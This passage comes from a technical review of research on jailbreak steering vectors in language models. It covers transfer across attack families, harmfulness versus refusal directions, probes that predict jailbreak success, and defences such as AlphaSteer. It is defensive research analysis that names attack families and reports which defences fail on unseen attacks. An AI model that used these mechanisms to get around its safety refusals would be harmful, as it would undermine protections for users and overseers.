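which gives p ≈ 17%. An observed rate of 35% is compatible with anything from 15 to 59%, and 55% with 32 to 77%. Most single cells in the pairwise tables therefore can't be told apart. Pooling helps, but the pooled attacks wrap many of the same requests, so they are not independent tests. Small samples are common in this field. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) compares eight attacks on 50 requests per model and expressly doesn't claim that the differences between them are statistically significant.

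Another problem, which more prompts wouldn't solve, is that most of the scores are at or near zero. On Qwen, 10 of the 12 vectors stop every attack. One of them might be barely strong enough and another three times as strong as necessary, and both would score zero. Ball and colleagues used a single steering strength. Weakening each vector until half of the attacks succeed again would give a proper ranking and show whether a family's own vector works at a lower strength than a vector from another family. If it did, transfer would be less complete than it appears from the zeros.

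### What the random vector controls for

The random vector shows that steering can stop jailbreaks by damaging the model's output. It prevents 29 to 43% of the attacks, although it carries no information about them. On Vicuna 13B it stopped all 20 distraction attacks because the model output only a line break. Without that target, the average attack success rate remaining under the random vector rises from 66% to 72%.

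The random vector's effect also varies a lot between target attacks. On MPT, 5% of the attacks with worked examples still succeed with the random vector applied, compared with 100% of those with the extra encyclopedia prompt. A 0% success rate for the worked-example attacks on MPT is therefore almost no evidence of transfer, because nearly any disturbance of that size breaks them.

The table includes only one random vector, which may not be typical. Testing several would have been an easy improvement. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested three. None had an effect at moderate strength, but one partly broke down the model's refusals when the added vector was larger than the activation itself.

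Still, the gap between roughly 3% and 57% or more is far too big to attribute to an unlucky choice of random vector. Ball and colleagues also note that most jailbreak vectors, unlike the random one, lead to a direct refusal, so something in the direction of the jailbreak vectors restores refusal.

That something may not be specific to jailbreaks. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to everything the model uses, so almost any meaningful vector might do better. A stricter control would be a meaningful vector that doesn't come from jailbreaks. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested such vectors on six models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families. They built the vectors from multiple-choice questions about traits such as openness, sycophancy and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems, then measured how steering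 changed the success of refusal suppression and prefix injection.

Steering along these vectors raised attack success by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. Whether a vector raised or lowered attack success often had little to do with the meaning of its trait. For instance, a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made the models more resistant. A vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicted its effect much better. On five of the six models, this cosine correlated at −0.92 to −0.95 with the effect on prefix injection, so vectors that pointed along the refusal direction reduced attack success. There was no clear relationship on the smallest model, which has 3 billion parameters.

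*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports a similar effect for two vectors built from harmless data, one from compliant and refusing answers to 100 harmless instructions and the other from requests for output in JSON, a data format. Adding either vector made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Two of Ball and colleagues' attack types also demand a data format, so subtracting the vectors for those attacks may restore refusal partly by pushing the model away from that format.

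So a vector can stop jailbreaks without containing anything about them, if it overlaps with refusal. The transfer results could mean that different attacks share a mechanism that the vectors capture, or that each vector simply pushes the model towards refusing, which would stop any attack. Steering with the Italian and happiness vectors from the cosine comparison could have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Ball and colleagues report no such results.

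### Adding the vectors instead

Ball and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, adding each vector while the models processed 70 harmful requests without any jailbreak. The objection about damage applies less here, because noise that can easily spoil a harmful answer is unlikely to produce one from a model that would otherwise refuse.

With the jailbreak vectors, Vicuna 13B gave harmful answers to 34–83% of the requests, Vicuna 7B to 43–89%, Qwen to 27–93% and MPT to 41–69%. With the random vector, the rates were 3%, 19%, 0% and 19%, respectively. Only the automatic judges scored these answers, so the rates may be somewhat too high, but the gap is again very large, which shows that the jailbreak vectors contain something that causes compliance.

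These scores vary enough to compare the sources. The suffix vector is again at or near the top on all three models that have one, scoring 79 to 93%. On Vicuna 7B, the distraction and encyclopedia vectors were the weakest when subtracted and are also among the weaker ones when added, at 47 and 50%. But the poems vector is weaker still when added, at 43%, even though subtracting it left only 2% of attacks working. A vector's strength when subtracted is therefore only a rough guide to its strength when added.

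### Layers and temperature

The main results come from one layer in the middle of each network. For Qwen, Ball and colleagues repeated the subtraction at four other layers, and also at layer 20 with a temperature of 0.7. Temperature sets how randomly the model chooses each token, and many chatbots use 0.7 by default. The table shows the average remaining success rates in percent.

| Setting | Lowest and highest of the 12 jailbreak vectors | Random vector |
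|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 62.5 to 73.8 | 76.7 |
| Layer 15 | 0.4 to 23.3 | 79.2 |
| Layer 20 (main experiment) | 0 to 0.8 | 61.3 |
| Layer 25 | 0.4 to 27.9 | 77.1 |
| Layer 40 | 24.6 to 42.9 | 77.1 |
| Layer 20, temperature 0.7 | 0 to 0.4 | 58.3 |

At layer 4, the jailbreak vectors are barely better than the random one. This suggests that what the attacks have in common isn't yet present there in a form that subtraction can undo. It also counts against the idea that any vector built from jailbreak prompts would work, because the layer 4 vectors come from the same prompts as the later ones.

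The drop at layer 40 means much less, because many of the outputs there were a single repeated token. Layer 40 is the model's last layer, so no later layer can process the change, and subtracting the same vector at every position probably favours the same few words. The random vector leaves 77% of attacks working at this layer, so it evidently does less damage. The jailbreak vectors lower the success rate further than this control by breaking the output more thoroughly, which is a good reason not to rely on the success rate alone.

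Scores at layers 15 and 25 aren't all zero, so they allow a comparison between sources, and they suggest that no source is best at every layer. Subtracting the data-format style vector leaves 0.4% of attacks working at layer 15 and 22.5% at layer 25. Subtracting the short-word vector leaves 4.2% working at layer 15 and 0.4% at layer 25. Some of the apparent differences between families may therefore depend on which layer the researchers chose.

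Results for Qwen may not carry over to the other models, either. *MechAudit-40* (2026), an audit of 40 attack mechanisms, found that the depth at which an attack most changes the activations depends on both the model (47% of the variation) and the attack (40%). It concludes that there is no "portable layer". A vector that is weak on Vicuna or MPT might work better a few layers earlier or later.

Raising the temperature made almost no difference to Qwen's results. Some attacks would fail on a second try at 0.7 even without steering, and Ball and colleagues don't report how often. But 11 of the 12 vectors left no attack working, while the random vector left 58% working, so chance failures can't explain much of the effect.

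### The cost to ordinary answers

Subtracting a jailbreak vector to restore refusal can also make the model worse at other tasks. Ball and colleagues measured this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy fell by up to 2.8 percentage points on the Vicuna models and MPT, by up to 5 points on the Llama models, and by 16 points on Qwen.

Qwen is also the model on which transfer works best, with three of 2,880 attacks still succeeding. The two results may be connected, since an intervention that is too strong for a model would stop more attacks and also reduce accuracy more. The vector's length can't be the only reason, because a random vector of the same length stops no more attacks on Qwen than on Vicuna 7B. Perhaps Qwen refused some of the test questions, which cover subjects such as law and medicine, but the accuracy figure alone doesn't distinguish a refusal from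 a wrong answer.

The sample answers also show some damage. When Ball and colleagues subtracted the amoral-adviser vector on Vicuna 13B, the model refused but got stuck repeating that various things are illegal. Vicuna 7B's refusal was fluent but contained a nonexistent word. Ball and colleagues suggest that tuning the layer and the steering strength would reduce such effects, and leave this to later work.

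The most important missing test is for over-refusal. It would be simple to subtract each jailbreak vector while the model answers harmless requests and count how many it refuses. Without this count, one can't tell whether steering helps the model recognize jailbreaks or just makes it likely to refuse any request. The second possibility is a concern because most of the jailbreak vectors point partly away from the harmfulness vector, so subtracting them adds some of that vector back. When Ball and colleagues added the harmfulness vector itself, Vicuna 13B refused to recommend online communities about gardening.

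Other studies have run this kind of test, with mixed results. Li and colleagues found that a trait vector aligned with the refusal direction sharply increased refusals of harmless prompts on Qwen models, while one pointing the opposite way reduced them. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports better results with a refusal direction taken from a model trained to resist jailbreaks. Adding it to the original Qwen3-8B made the model refuse jailbreaks again. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed near zero at moderate strengths and rose to about 21% only at the highest. Selective steering is therefore possible, but it depends on the strength, and Ball and colleagues tested only one strength.

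### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the full experiment, with a separate vector for each attack family tested on every other family, on text models from 2025 or 2026. The Qwen3-8B result shows that steering can still restore refusal on a 2025 model, but it uses a single direction learned from a defence, so it doesn't test whether one attack family's vector stops another family's attacks.

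Related work gives some indirect evidence both for and against transfer. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) found that a steering defence trained on some jailbreak families did worse on families it had not seen. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) found good transfer between jailbreak directions from different datasets in a model that reads images. A direct replication would need only open models and a few thousand short runs per model, which is little compute by current standards. However, it would also need attacks that still succeed often enough to build vectors from, and finding those was already the obstacle with Llama 2 and Llama 3.

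## What the vectors have in common

Adding the jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests raised harmful compliance far more than adding a random vector did, and subtracting them restored refusal across families. Neither result shows which part of a vector is responsible. Ball and colleagues suspected that the attacks work by making a request look less harmful to the model. To test this, they removed the harmfulness direction from every jailbreak vector and repeated the transfer experiment.

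### Taking the harmfulness direction out

The formula for the removal is

r = v − (v·h / |h|²) h

Here v is a jailbreak vector, h is the harmfulness vector, and r is the harmfulness-removed vector. For example, v could be the earlier toy jailbreak vector (2, −3, 0) and h could be (1, 2, 0).

1. v·h = 2 × 1 + (−3) × 2 + 0 × 0 = −4
2. |h|² = 1 + 4 = 5
3. r = (2, −3, 0) + 0.8 × (1, 2, 0) = (2.8, −1.4, 0)

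The dot product of r and h is zero, so the two are perpendicular. The negative number in the first step means this jailbreak moves activations against the harmfulness direction, h. Subtracting v from an activation therefore adds 0.8h back, along with other changes. Subtracting r makes only those other changes and does not undo the attack's effect on the activation's component along h.

In the Vicuna models and Qwen, every jailbreak vector had a moderately high negative cosine with h. Yet removing h made the vectors only slightly less similar to each other. This is less surprising than it sounds. If two jailbreak vectors have a cosine of c with each other and −a with h, their cosine after the removal is

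(c − a²) / (1 − a²)

If two jailbreak vectors have a cosine similarity of c = 0.6, and each has a cosine of a = 0.4 with the direction h, removing their components along h lowers their similarity only to 0.52. With a = 0.7, it would fall to 0.22. At a = 0.4, just 16% of each vector's squared length lies along h, so most of their similarity must come from other directions. But cosine similarity weights every part of a vector by its length, whether or not that part affects the model's answer.

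### The effect on transfer

The removal had a much larger effect on steering. The table gives average remaining success rates in percent.

| Model | Original vectors | Harmfulness-removed vectors | Random vector | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 | 72 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 | 69 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 | 48 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 | 3 |
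| Llama 2 13B | 0 | 58.3 | 80.3 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5 | 18.8 | 85.3 | 20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1 | 35.4 | 57.2 | 49 |

The last column is this report's calculation, not the paper's. It is the rise caused by the removal, divided by the gap between the original vectors and the random one. For Vicuna 13B, this is (48.0 − 2.3) / (66.2 − 2.3), or about 72%.

The figure for Llama 3 8B also differs from the paper's summary table, which gives 35.37% for both Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, with identical standard deviations. In the detailed results, the two vectors for Llama 3 8B score 37.5% and 0%, which average 18.75%. The three for Llama 3.2 3B average 35.37%, so the summary entry for Llama 3 8B is almost certainly a copying error. If that entry were right, the share for Llama 3 8B would be 40% rather than 20%. The summary averages for the four susceptible models also differ from the detailed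 ones by up to 1.5 points, apparently because they leave out the amoral adviser as a target.

The shares assume that a vector with no useful content would perform like the random vector. That is debatable, because the random vector stops some attacks by breaking the output. If the baseline is instead the 100% attack success rate without steering, the share falls from 72% to 47% for Vicuna 13B and from 48% to 30% for Qwen. Neither set of shares measures how much of the mechanism is harmfulness, because a vector that is stronger than necessary could lose a large component before any attack succeeds.

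For the Llama models, the individual results can again be calculated from the means and standard deviations. After the harmfulness component was removed on Llama 2, the distraction vector let through 16 of 20 combined attacks and 5 of 17 distraction attacks, while the combined-attack vector let through 13 of 20 combined attacks and 10 of 17 distraction attacks. So the removal also weakens a vector against its own family, and the harmfulness component can't be useful only for transfer. On Llama 3, the combined-attack vector still stopped every attack. The distraction vector still stopped all distraction attacks but let through 15 of the 20 combined attacks, up from two.

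### Which vectors depend on it

The averages hide large differences between source families. The next table gives the remaining success rates for each harmfulness-removed vector on the four susceptible models, rounded to whole percentages.

| Harmfulness-removed vector | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play: amoral adviser | 60 | 42 | 15 | 7 |
| Role-play: evil confidant | 62 | 23 | 14 | 5 |
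| Role-play: unrestricted mode | 62 | 49 | 43 | – |
| Worked examples in a data format | 71 | 50 | 26 | 13 |
| Optimised suffix, fitted to the request | 47 | 40 | 6 | – |
| Refusal suppression | 20 | 26 | 26 | 5 |
| Style rules: short words | 10 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Style rules: data format | 43 | 27 | 53 | 1 |
| Distraction | 68 | 68 | 29 | 8 |
| Request among poems | 51 | 61 | 16 | 10 |
| Encyclopedia article | 53 | 61 | 85 | 7 |
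| Request cut into pieces | 30 | 38 | – | – |
| Prefix injection | 53 | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| Random vector | 66 | 57 | 61 | 71 |

The short-word vector works almost as well without the harmfulness component, and the refusal-suppression vector also keeps much of its effect. Both come from prompts that restrict the wording of the answer, so subtracting these vectors might push the model back towards its usual phrasing, which includes its standard refusals. This is only a guess, and the data-format vector doesn't fit it well. That vector also comes from style rules, but on Qwen it leaves 53% of attacks working.

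At the other extreme, removing harmfulness from the encyclopedia vector on Qwen raises the share of attacks that still work from 0.4% to 85%, well above the random vector's share. On Qwen and the two Vicuna models, 6 of the 38 harmfulness-removed vectors let through more attacks than the random vector does. These six probably damage the output less than the random vector does and no longer do much to restore refusal.

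Removing the component along h also shortens the vectors, but this is no reason to dismiss their weaker effect. Ball and colleagues don't say whether they rescaled the vectors to a common length afterwards. If they didn't, the other components kept their old strength, and only the part along h was missing. If they did, the other components became somewhat stronger (by about 9% when a = 0.4), so the test slightly understates the importance of h.

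A more serious gap is that Ball and colleagues report no matching control. Such a control would remove another meaningful direction, such as one for prompt length, that makes up as much of the jailbreak vectors as h does. If that weakened transfer just as much, the effect would not be specific to harmfulness. A random direction would not work as a control because, in 5,120 dimensions, removing it would take out almost nothing. It would also help to run the opposite experiment, subtracting only the component along h to see whether refusal returns. Ball and colleagues do not report this experiment, or whether the vectors can still cause harmful compliance when added after the harmfulness component is removed.

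### The exception of MPT

Removing the h component from v changed almost nothing on MPT. This may be because h is a poor measure of harmfulness for this model, which is a simpler explanation than a shared jailbreak mechanism unrelated to harmfulness. MPT's jailbreak vectors don't have the clear negative cosines with h that the other models' vectors have. If v and h are nearly perpendicular, the formula removes almost nothing from v, so the experiment nearly repeats the original one.

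The sample answers support this explanation. When Ball and colleagues added h to harmless questions, the two Vicunas and Qwen refused. MPT began by declining to take sides on a question about peaceful advocacy, then gave the advice anyway. One example isn't much evidence, but if h doesn't reliably make MPT refuse, it is a poor test of whether the attacks work by suppressing refusal. The MPT vectors do transfer to other families, so they share something useful that this h doesn't capture.

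### How far the attacks lower the signal

Ball and colleagues also measured harmfulness without steering. They computed the cosine between h and the activation at each token, from 20 tokens before the end of the instruction to 20 after it. With plain harmful requests, the cosine rises rapidly towards the end of the instruction and tends to fall again during the answer. With successful jailbreaks, it is lower at the end of the instruction. They found this pattern across the models, but the differences were largest on Vicuna 13B and much smaller on MPT.

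However, the size of the drop does not track how often an attack succeeds. Distraction and the poems tend to lower the signal most, yet the poems succeed on only 30 to 63% of requests, depending on the model. On Qwen, the evil-confidant prompt lowers the signal comparatively little but succeeds 96% of the time.

Part of the mismatch may come from where the signal is measured. The distraction and poem prompts both end with a harmless writing task, so the token at the end of the instruction follows harmless text rather than the harmful request, which could by itself lower the signal. The averages also include only prompts on which the attack succeeded. An attack that rarely works can still cause a large drop when it does, so there is no strong reason to expect the drop to match the overall success rate. Comparing successful and failed attempts within the same family would be a better test.

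A threshold could also account for some of the mismatch. Once the signal is low enough that the model answers, lowering it further doesn't help the attacker. Ball and colleagues suggest two other possibilities, following Wei and colleagues' training explanations. The model may detect the harm without this triggering a refusal, or the pressure to follow instructions may outweigh a harmfulness signal that is still fairly high.

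The second harmfulness vector, averaged over all tokens of the prompt, gave similar results, but the drops were smaller on every model except MPT. The paper doesn't report a removal test with this vector. That test would have been useful because the original vector may measure refusal.

### Recognised harm or the decision to refuse

The models refuse most of the harmful requests used to compute h and normally answer the harmless ones. The two sets therefore differ in both harmfulness and refusal, so comparing them can't separate one property from the other. The vector h also appears to have been read from a template token that mainly encodes refusal, which makes the problem worse.

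Zhao and colleagues separated the two by looking at cases where they come apart. Some harmful requests get an answer, and some harmless ones get a refusal, such as a question about an options-trading strategy called a strangle. For each activation a, they computed

s = cos(a, mean of refused harmful requests) − cos(a, mean of answered harmless requests)

A positive score means the activation is closer to the refused harmful requests. Answered harmful requests mostly had positive scores at the last instruction token and negative ones at the last template token, while refused harmless requests showed the reverse. This is why Zhao and colleagues place harmfulness at the first position and refusal at the second. The harmfulness and refusal directions are also quite different, with an average cosine of only about 0.1 on Llama 2 7B. For comparison, the refusal direction has an average cosine of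 0.57 with the activations of refused instructions and −0.14 with those of accepted ones.

The drop that Ball and colleagues measured may therefore be partly a sign that the attack worked, rather than an explanation of why it worked. At a template token, a successful jailbreak may look like a harmless request simply because the model is about to answer both.

Zhao and colleagues also applied their score to successful jailbreaks on three models. The table gives the percentage that still counted as harmful at the last instruction token, based on the score averaged over all layers.

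| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 100 | 91 | 100 |
| Jailbreak template | 100 | 100 | 54 |
| Persuasive rewriting | 42 | 65 | 75 |

Optimised suffixes almost never hide a request's harmfulness, but persuasive rewriting often does, perhaps because it changes the words of the request, whereas a suffix leaves them in place. The exact percentages depend on the threshold between harmful and harmless. Zhao and colleagues set it at zero and acknowledge that this may not be the best choice.

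The suffix result helps to interpret the removal test. On Vicuna 13B, the original suffix vector stopped every attack, while the version with harmfulness removed left 47% of them working. If suffixes barely affect the model's recognition of harm, a true harmfulness direction should make up little of their vector, and removing it should barely weaken the vector. The large drop in effectiveness suggests that h contains a good deal of refusal. The models are different, though, and on Qwen the same removal left only 6% of attacks working.

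Work by Zhao and colleagues gives another reason to suspect that the vectors share a loss of refusal. They computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for different kinds of harm. On Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other kinds of harm, compared with 0.89 for the matching refusal direction. Jailbreak vectors are averaged over requests on many topics, which would preserve a loss of refusal better than a loss of recognised harm, because the harmfulness direction differs somewhat from topic to topic.

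### Different attacks, different signals

If some attacks suppress refusal and others hide the harm, there may be no single signal that all jailbreaks lower. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HARC* with three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. Using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, they took the harmfulness direction from the last instruction token and the refusal direction from a template token after it. They measured how far successful attacks moved the model's activations along each direction at layer 27.

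- The persona attack lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high.
- The rewriting attack lowered the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal high.
- The attack that hides a request in program code lowered both.

Qwen2.5 7B showed similar patterns. For role-play, the text that models write provides further evidence. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Qin et al., 2026) found that a model can comply with a harmful role-play request even when it acknowledges the safety risk in its reasoning. This is consistent with role-play suppressing refusal without hiding the harm from the model.

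The rewriting result is harder to explain, because the model answers even though the refusal signal is still high before the answer begins. This contradicts Chua and colleagues' general description of successful attacks as suppressing refusal during the prompt. Either the direction at layer 27 doesn't capture everything that determines whether the model answers, or something else can override it. Chua and colleagues measured these signals without steering them, so the results show what accompanies each attack rather than what causes it to succeed.

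These findings may be compatible with broad transfer, because the layers differ. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar around layer 12 and diverge in the late layers. Ball and colleagues steered in the middle of each network, which was layer 16 for Llama 3 8B, a similar model. If the two directions still overlap there, subtracting one family's vector could raise both signals at once, which would stop attacks that rely on lowering either one.

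The signals also change once the model starts answering. Chua and colleagues built new harmfulness and refusal directions from activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of the answer. Over these tokens, both signals were high for the persona and rewriting attacks, as for ordinary harmful text, although the two attacks had looked quite different in the prompt. With the code attack, both signals were weaker but still distinct from those for harmless text. Ball and colleagues subtracted their vectors at every position, including the answer, so the vectors may work partly by strengthening signals during the answer, when the attacks no longer suppress them. Steering only the prompt in one run and only the answer in another would show where the transfer happens.

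Chua and colleagues then trained models so that harmful prompts activate the harmfulness and refusal directions together. This cut the average attack success rate by more than three quarters on both main models. The result fits the idea that attacks exploit the separation between the two directions. But the training also included explicit examples of refusals, so coupling the directions may not be the only cause of the improvement.

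### What remains after the removal

Most of the vectors still stop more attacks than a random vector after harmfulness is removed from them. Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing harmfulness is a central and mostly shared mechanism, but not the only one. They also caution that one vector may not capture every aspect of harmfulness, in which case the removal would be incomplete.

The distinction between harmfulness and refusal makes this caution more important. Suppose that h is really a refusal direction and that recognised harm lies along another direction, with a cosine of 0.1 between them. Removing h from a jailbreak vector would then remove only 1% of the squared length of any recognised-harm component. The rest of that component could restore refusal by itself. When Zhao and colleagues added their harmfulness direction to Llama 3 at layer 9, the model refused 94% of harmless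 instructions. The transfer that survives the removal of h might therefore come from harmfulness. Testing this would require removing both directions from the jailbreak vectors.

Research on optimised suffixes provides some evidence that the remaining part matters. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied what predicts whether a suffix made for one request also works on another. They generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models and split the change each suffix causes into a part along the refusal direction and a part perpendicular to it. They built their refusal direction in much the same way as h.

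A larger push away from refusal was the most consistent predictor of jailbreak success. Larger shifts perpendicular to that direction also predicted success on all four models when tested alone, though only weakly on Vicuna. When the analysis included both kinds of shift and how strongly the request itself activates refusal, larger perpendicular shifts were still associated with more success on Qwen and Llama 3.2, but with less on Vicuna and Llama 2. The study calls the role of perpendicular shifts secondary and dependent on the model.

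That analysis measures only the length of the perpendicular shift. Two suffixes can move activations equally far in unrelated directions and get the same value, so the finding does not show that the attacks share anything beyond the push away from refusal. Testing for that would require comparing the directions of the perpendicular shifts across attack families, not only among suffixes.

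## Probes and learned defences tested on unseen families

Ball and colleagues found that a vector from one attack family usually stops attacks from the others. Other researchers have trained classifiers and defences on some families and tested them on new ones, with much less encouraging results. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues even conclude in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024 preprint, revised November 2025) that different jailbreaks exploit non-overlapping features of the prompt.

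### Predicting which attempts succeed

Kirch and colleagues applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the prompts on Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Ministral 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They count 10,800 attempts, which is 300 more than 35 × 300, so the total may include the 300 requests with no attack applied. Ball and colleagues' collection also includes some of these methods, such as prefix injection and the amoral-adviser role-play.

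A judge model labelled each answer as a successful or failed jailbreak. Kirch and colleagues then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict this label from the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Their linear probe multiplies each number in the activation *a* by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

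probability of success = sigmoid(w · a + b)

A linear probe separates predicted success from predicted failure with a flat boundary, while a non-linear probe can learn a curved one. The most useful non-linear probe passes the activation through eight intermediate units, each of which can switch off for some inputs, before predicting. For the main results, both kinds of probe take the average of the activations from all layers as input.

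When the test prompts came from the same attack methods as the training prompts, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on the two Llama models and Ministral, and at least 70% of the time on Qwen and Gemma. Chance was 50%. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn. Mean accuracy on the held-out method was typically under 70% and often below chance, and few probes exceeded 80%. Ministral was the exception, and its accuracy was consistently higher for every kind of probe.

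This is good evidence that the probes did not learn a general sign of success, but separate mechanisms are not the only possible explanation. A probe can score well on known methods by recognising the method. Suppose one method succeeds on 270 of 300 requests and another on 90 of 300. To make half of the examples successes, the researchers drop a third of the successes at random, which leaves 180 successes and 30 failures for the first method, and 60 successes and 210 failures for the second. A probe that always predicts success for the first method and failure for the second is right in 390 of 480 cases, or 81%. It has learned nothing about why an individual attempt succeeds, so it has no basis for predictions about a third method. The paper reports balancing each dataset, but not each method within it, so the probes may have used this shortcut.

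Some models' probes also had few successful attacks to train on. On Llama 3.2 3B, the best method succeeded on 14% of requests, or about 42 of 300, and the median method on 2%. Ministral had the highest median of the five models, at 26%. Its probes may transfer better because they were trained on more successful attacks, or because the model, as Kirch and colleagues note, has had little safety training.

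They also acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes can't detect. Their results therefore count against a simple signal of jailbreak success that works across families, but they don't rule out every common mechanism.

### Steering with the probes

Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to steer the models, to test whether the features that predict jailbreak success can cause it. For a linear probe, they added or subtracted a multiple of its weight vector at every token position in a middle layer. A non-linear probe has no single direction to add, because the change that raises its prediction depends on the activation. For these probes, they computed the best small change for each activation, applied it, and repeated the process to move the probe's output towards a chosen target. They kept only settings that barely changed scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

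Steering towards predicted jailbreak success with the non-linear probe nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers. Steering in the opposite direction reduced harmful answers more than a simple round of safety fine-tuning did. Linear probes could also reduce harmful answers, but their effects were weaker in both directions.

But the two kinds of probe differed only modestly in accuracy. A probe's accuracy at predicting jailbreak success is therefore a poor guide to how well it steers. The evidence against universal features comes from tests of prediction. The steering experiments used 100 harmful requests without jailbreaks, so they don't show whether a probe trained on some families can stop attacks from another family.

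### A refusal vector with a detector attached

A defence has to do more than make the model refuse. It also has to leave harmless requests alone, which adding a fixed refusal vector to every activation does not. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replaced the fixed vector with one that depends on the activation:

new activation = a + λΔa

Here λ is the steering strength and Δ is a matrix that they compute in two steps.

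1. They collect activations from harmless prompts and find the directions along which these have almost no component. A matrix P keeps only those directions, so Pa is close to zero for a harmless prompt.
2. They fit the rest of Δ so that it turns the activations of malicious prompts into a refusal vector r, using only what P has kept.

The fit has the same target r for every malicious prompt. It follows from Sheng and colleagues' solution, although they don't write it this way, that

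Δa = (w · Pa) r

where w is a list of weights. AlphaSteer therefore always pushes along the same line. The activation only determines how hard it pushes and, in principle, whether it pushes towards refusal or away from it. In effect, AlphaSteer is a linear probe whose output sets the strength of a refusal vector.

For a toy example, suppose activations have three numbers, the model refuses when the first is above 3, and the third is always zero for harmless prompts. Let r be (4, 0, 0). A jailbreak from the training data gives (1, 1, 2). P reduces this to (0, 0, 2), which the fit turns into (4, 0, 0). Adding that raises the first number to 5, so the model refuses. A jailbreak from a new family gives (1, 3, 0.5). It lowers the first number just as far, but its third number is only a quarter as large, so the defence adds only (1, 0, 0). The first number rises to 2, and the model still complies.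 Adding r itself would have raised the first number to 5 in both cases and stopped both attacks.

Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on seven kinds of attack and compared it with adding r to every prompt. The table gives the results as percentages. The harmless questions sound dangerous but are safe to answer, and the maths problems are school-level.

| Model | Steering | Attacks blocked | Harmless questions answered | Maths problems solved |
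|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 48 | 92 | 81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | r on every prompt | 100 | 4 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlphaSteer | 92 | 91 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 21 | 97 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | r on every prompt | 100 | 72 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlphaSteer | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 25 | 82 | 79 |
| Gemma 2 9B | r on every prompt | 99 | 6 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlphaSteer | 98 | 79 | 79 |

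The unconditional push blocks nearly all attacks, including role-play, optimised suffixes and ciphers. But a model that refuses almost every question will also refuse jailbreaks, so this is weak evidence of what the attacks have in common. Qwen still answered most of the harmless questions but solved almost no maths problems, which suggests that steering also damaged its output.

AlphaSteer does far better on harmless prompts in this comparison, though this advantage may depend on the setting. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) presents a rival method that sets the steering strength separately for each token. In that paper's comparison, AlphaSteer had the worse trade-off on all three models, especially on Qwen2.5 7B.

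### AlphaSteer on unseen families

In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen and colleagues trained AlphaSteer on a growing list of attack families and tested each version on six families, using Mistral 7B. The six are optimised suffixes, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz, PAIR, TAP and a few-shot attack. AutoDAN evolves long prompts with a genetic algorithm, and GPTFuzz mutates jailbreak templates written by people. PAIR and TAP use a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly until the target answers. Chen and colleagues group the few-shot attack with the long templates.

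The scores are from StrongREJECT, a judge that grades how harmful and specific an answer is on a scale from 0 to 100. Lower scores are safer. A score of 35 does not mean that 35% of attacks succeeded. An asterisk marks a family absent from the training data.

| Family tested | No defence | Trained on suffixes | Suffixes and AutoDAN | Suffixes, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
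| Optimised suffix | 63.3 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| AutoDAN | 74.7 | 35.8* | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| GPTFuzz | 51.3 | 27.1* | 24.4* | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| PAIR | 62.9 | 38.5* | 37.5* | 35.7* | 7.8 |
| TAP | 65.5 | 41.3* | 38.4* | 36.7* | 7.2 |
| Few-shot | 40.6 | 18.8* | 16.7* | 16.4* | 6.8 |

Much of the protection from training on suffixes alone transfers to the five unseen families. Their average score falls from 59 without the defence to 32 with it. Training on all six families lowers that average to about 5, so suffixes alone provide half of the possible improvement. The share ranges from 42% for TAP to 64% for the few-shot attack. Chen and colleagues present this result as a failure to generalise, which it is for someone who wants to deploy the defence.

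Training on more attack families improves the defence against unseen ones surprisingly little. Adding AutoDAN and GPTFuzz to the training data lowers the PAIR score by less than 3 points and the TAP score by less than 5. Chen and colleagues added PAIR, TAP and the few-shot attack together, so the table can't show whether training on PAIR would stop the closely related TAP. It also lacks the reverse test, in which the defence is trained on rewritten requests and tested on suffixes.

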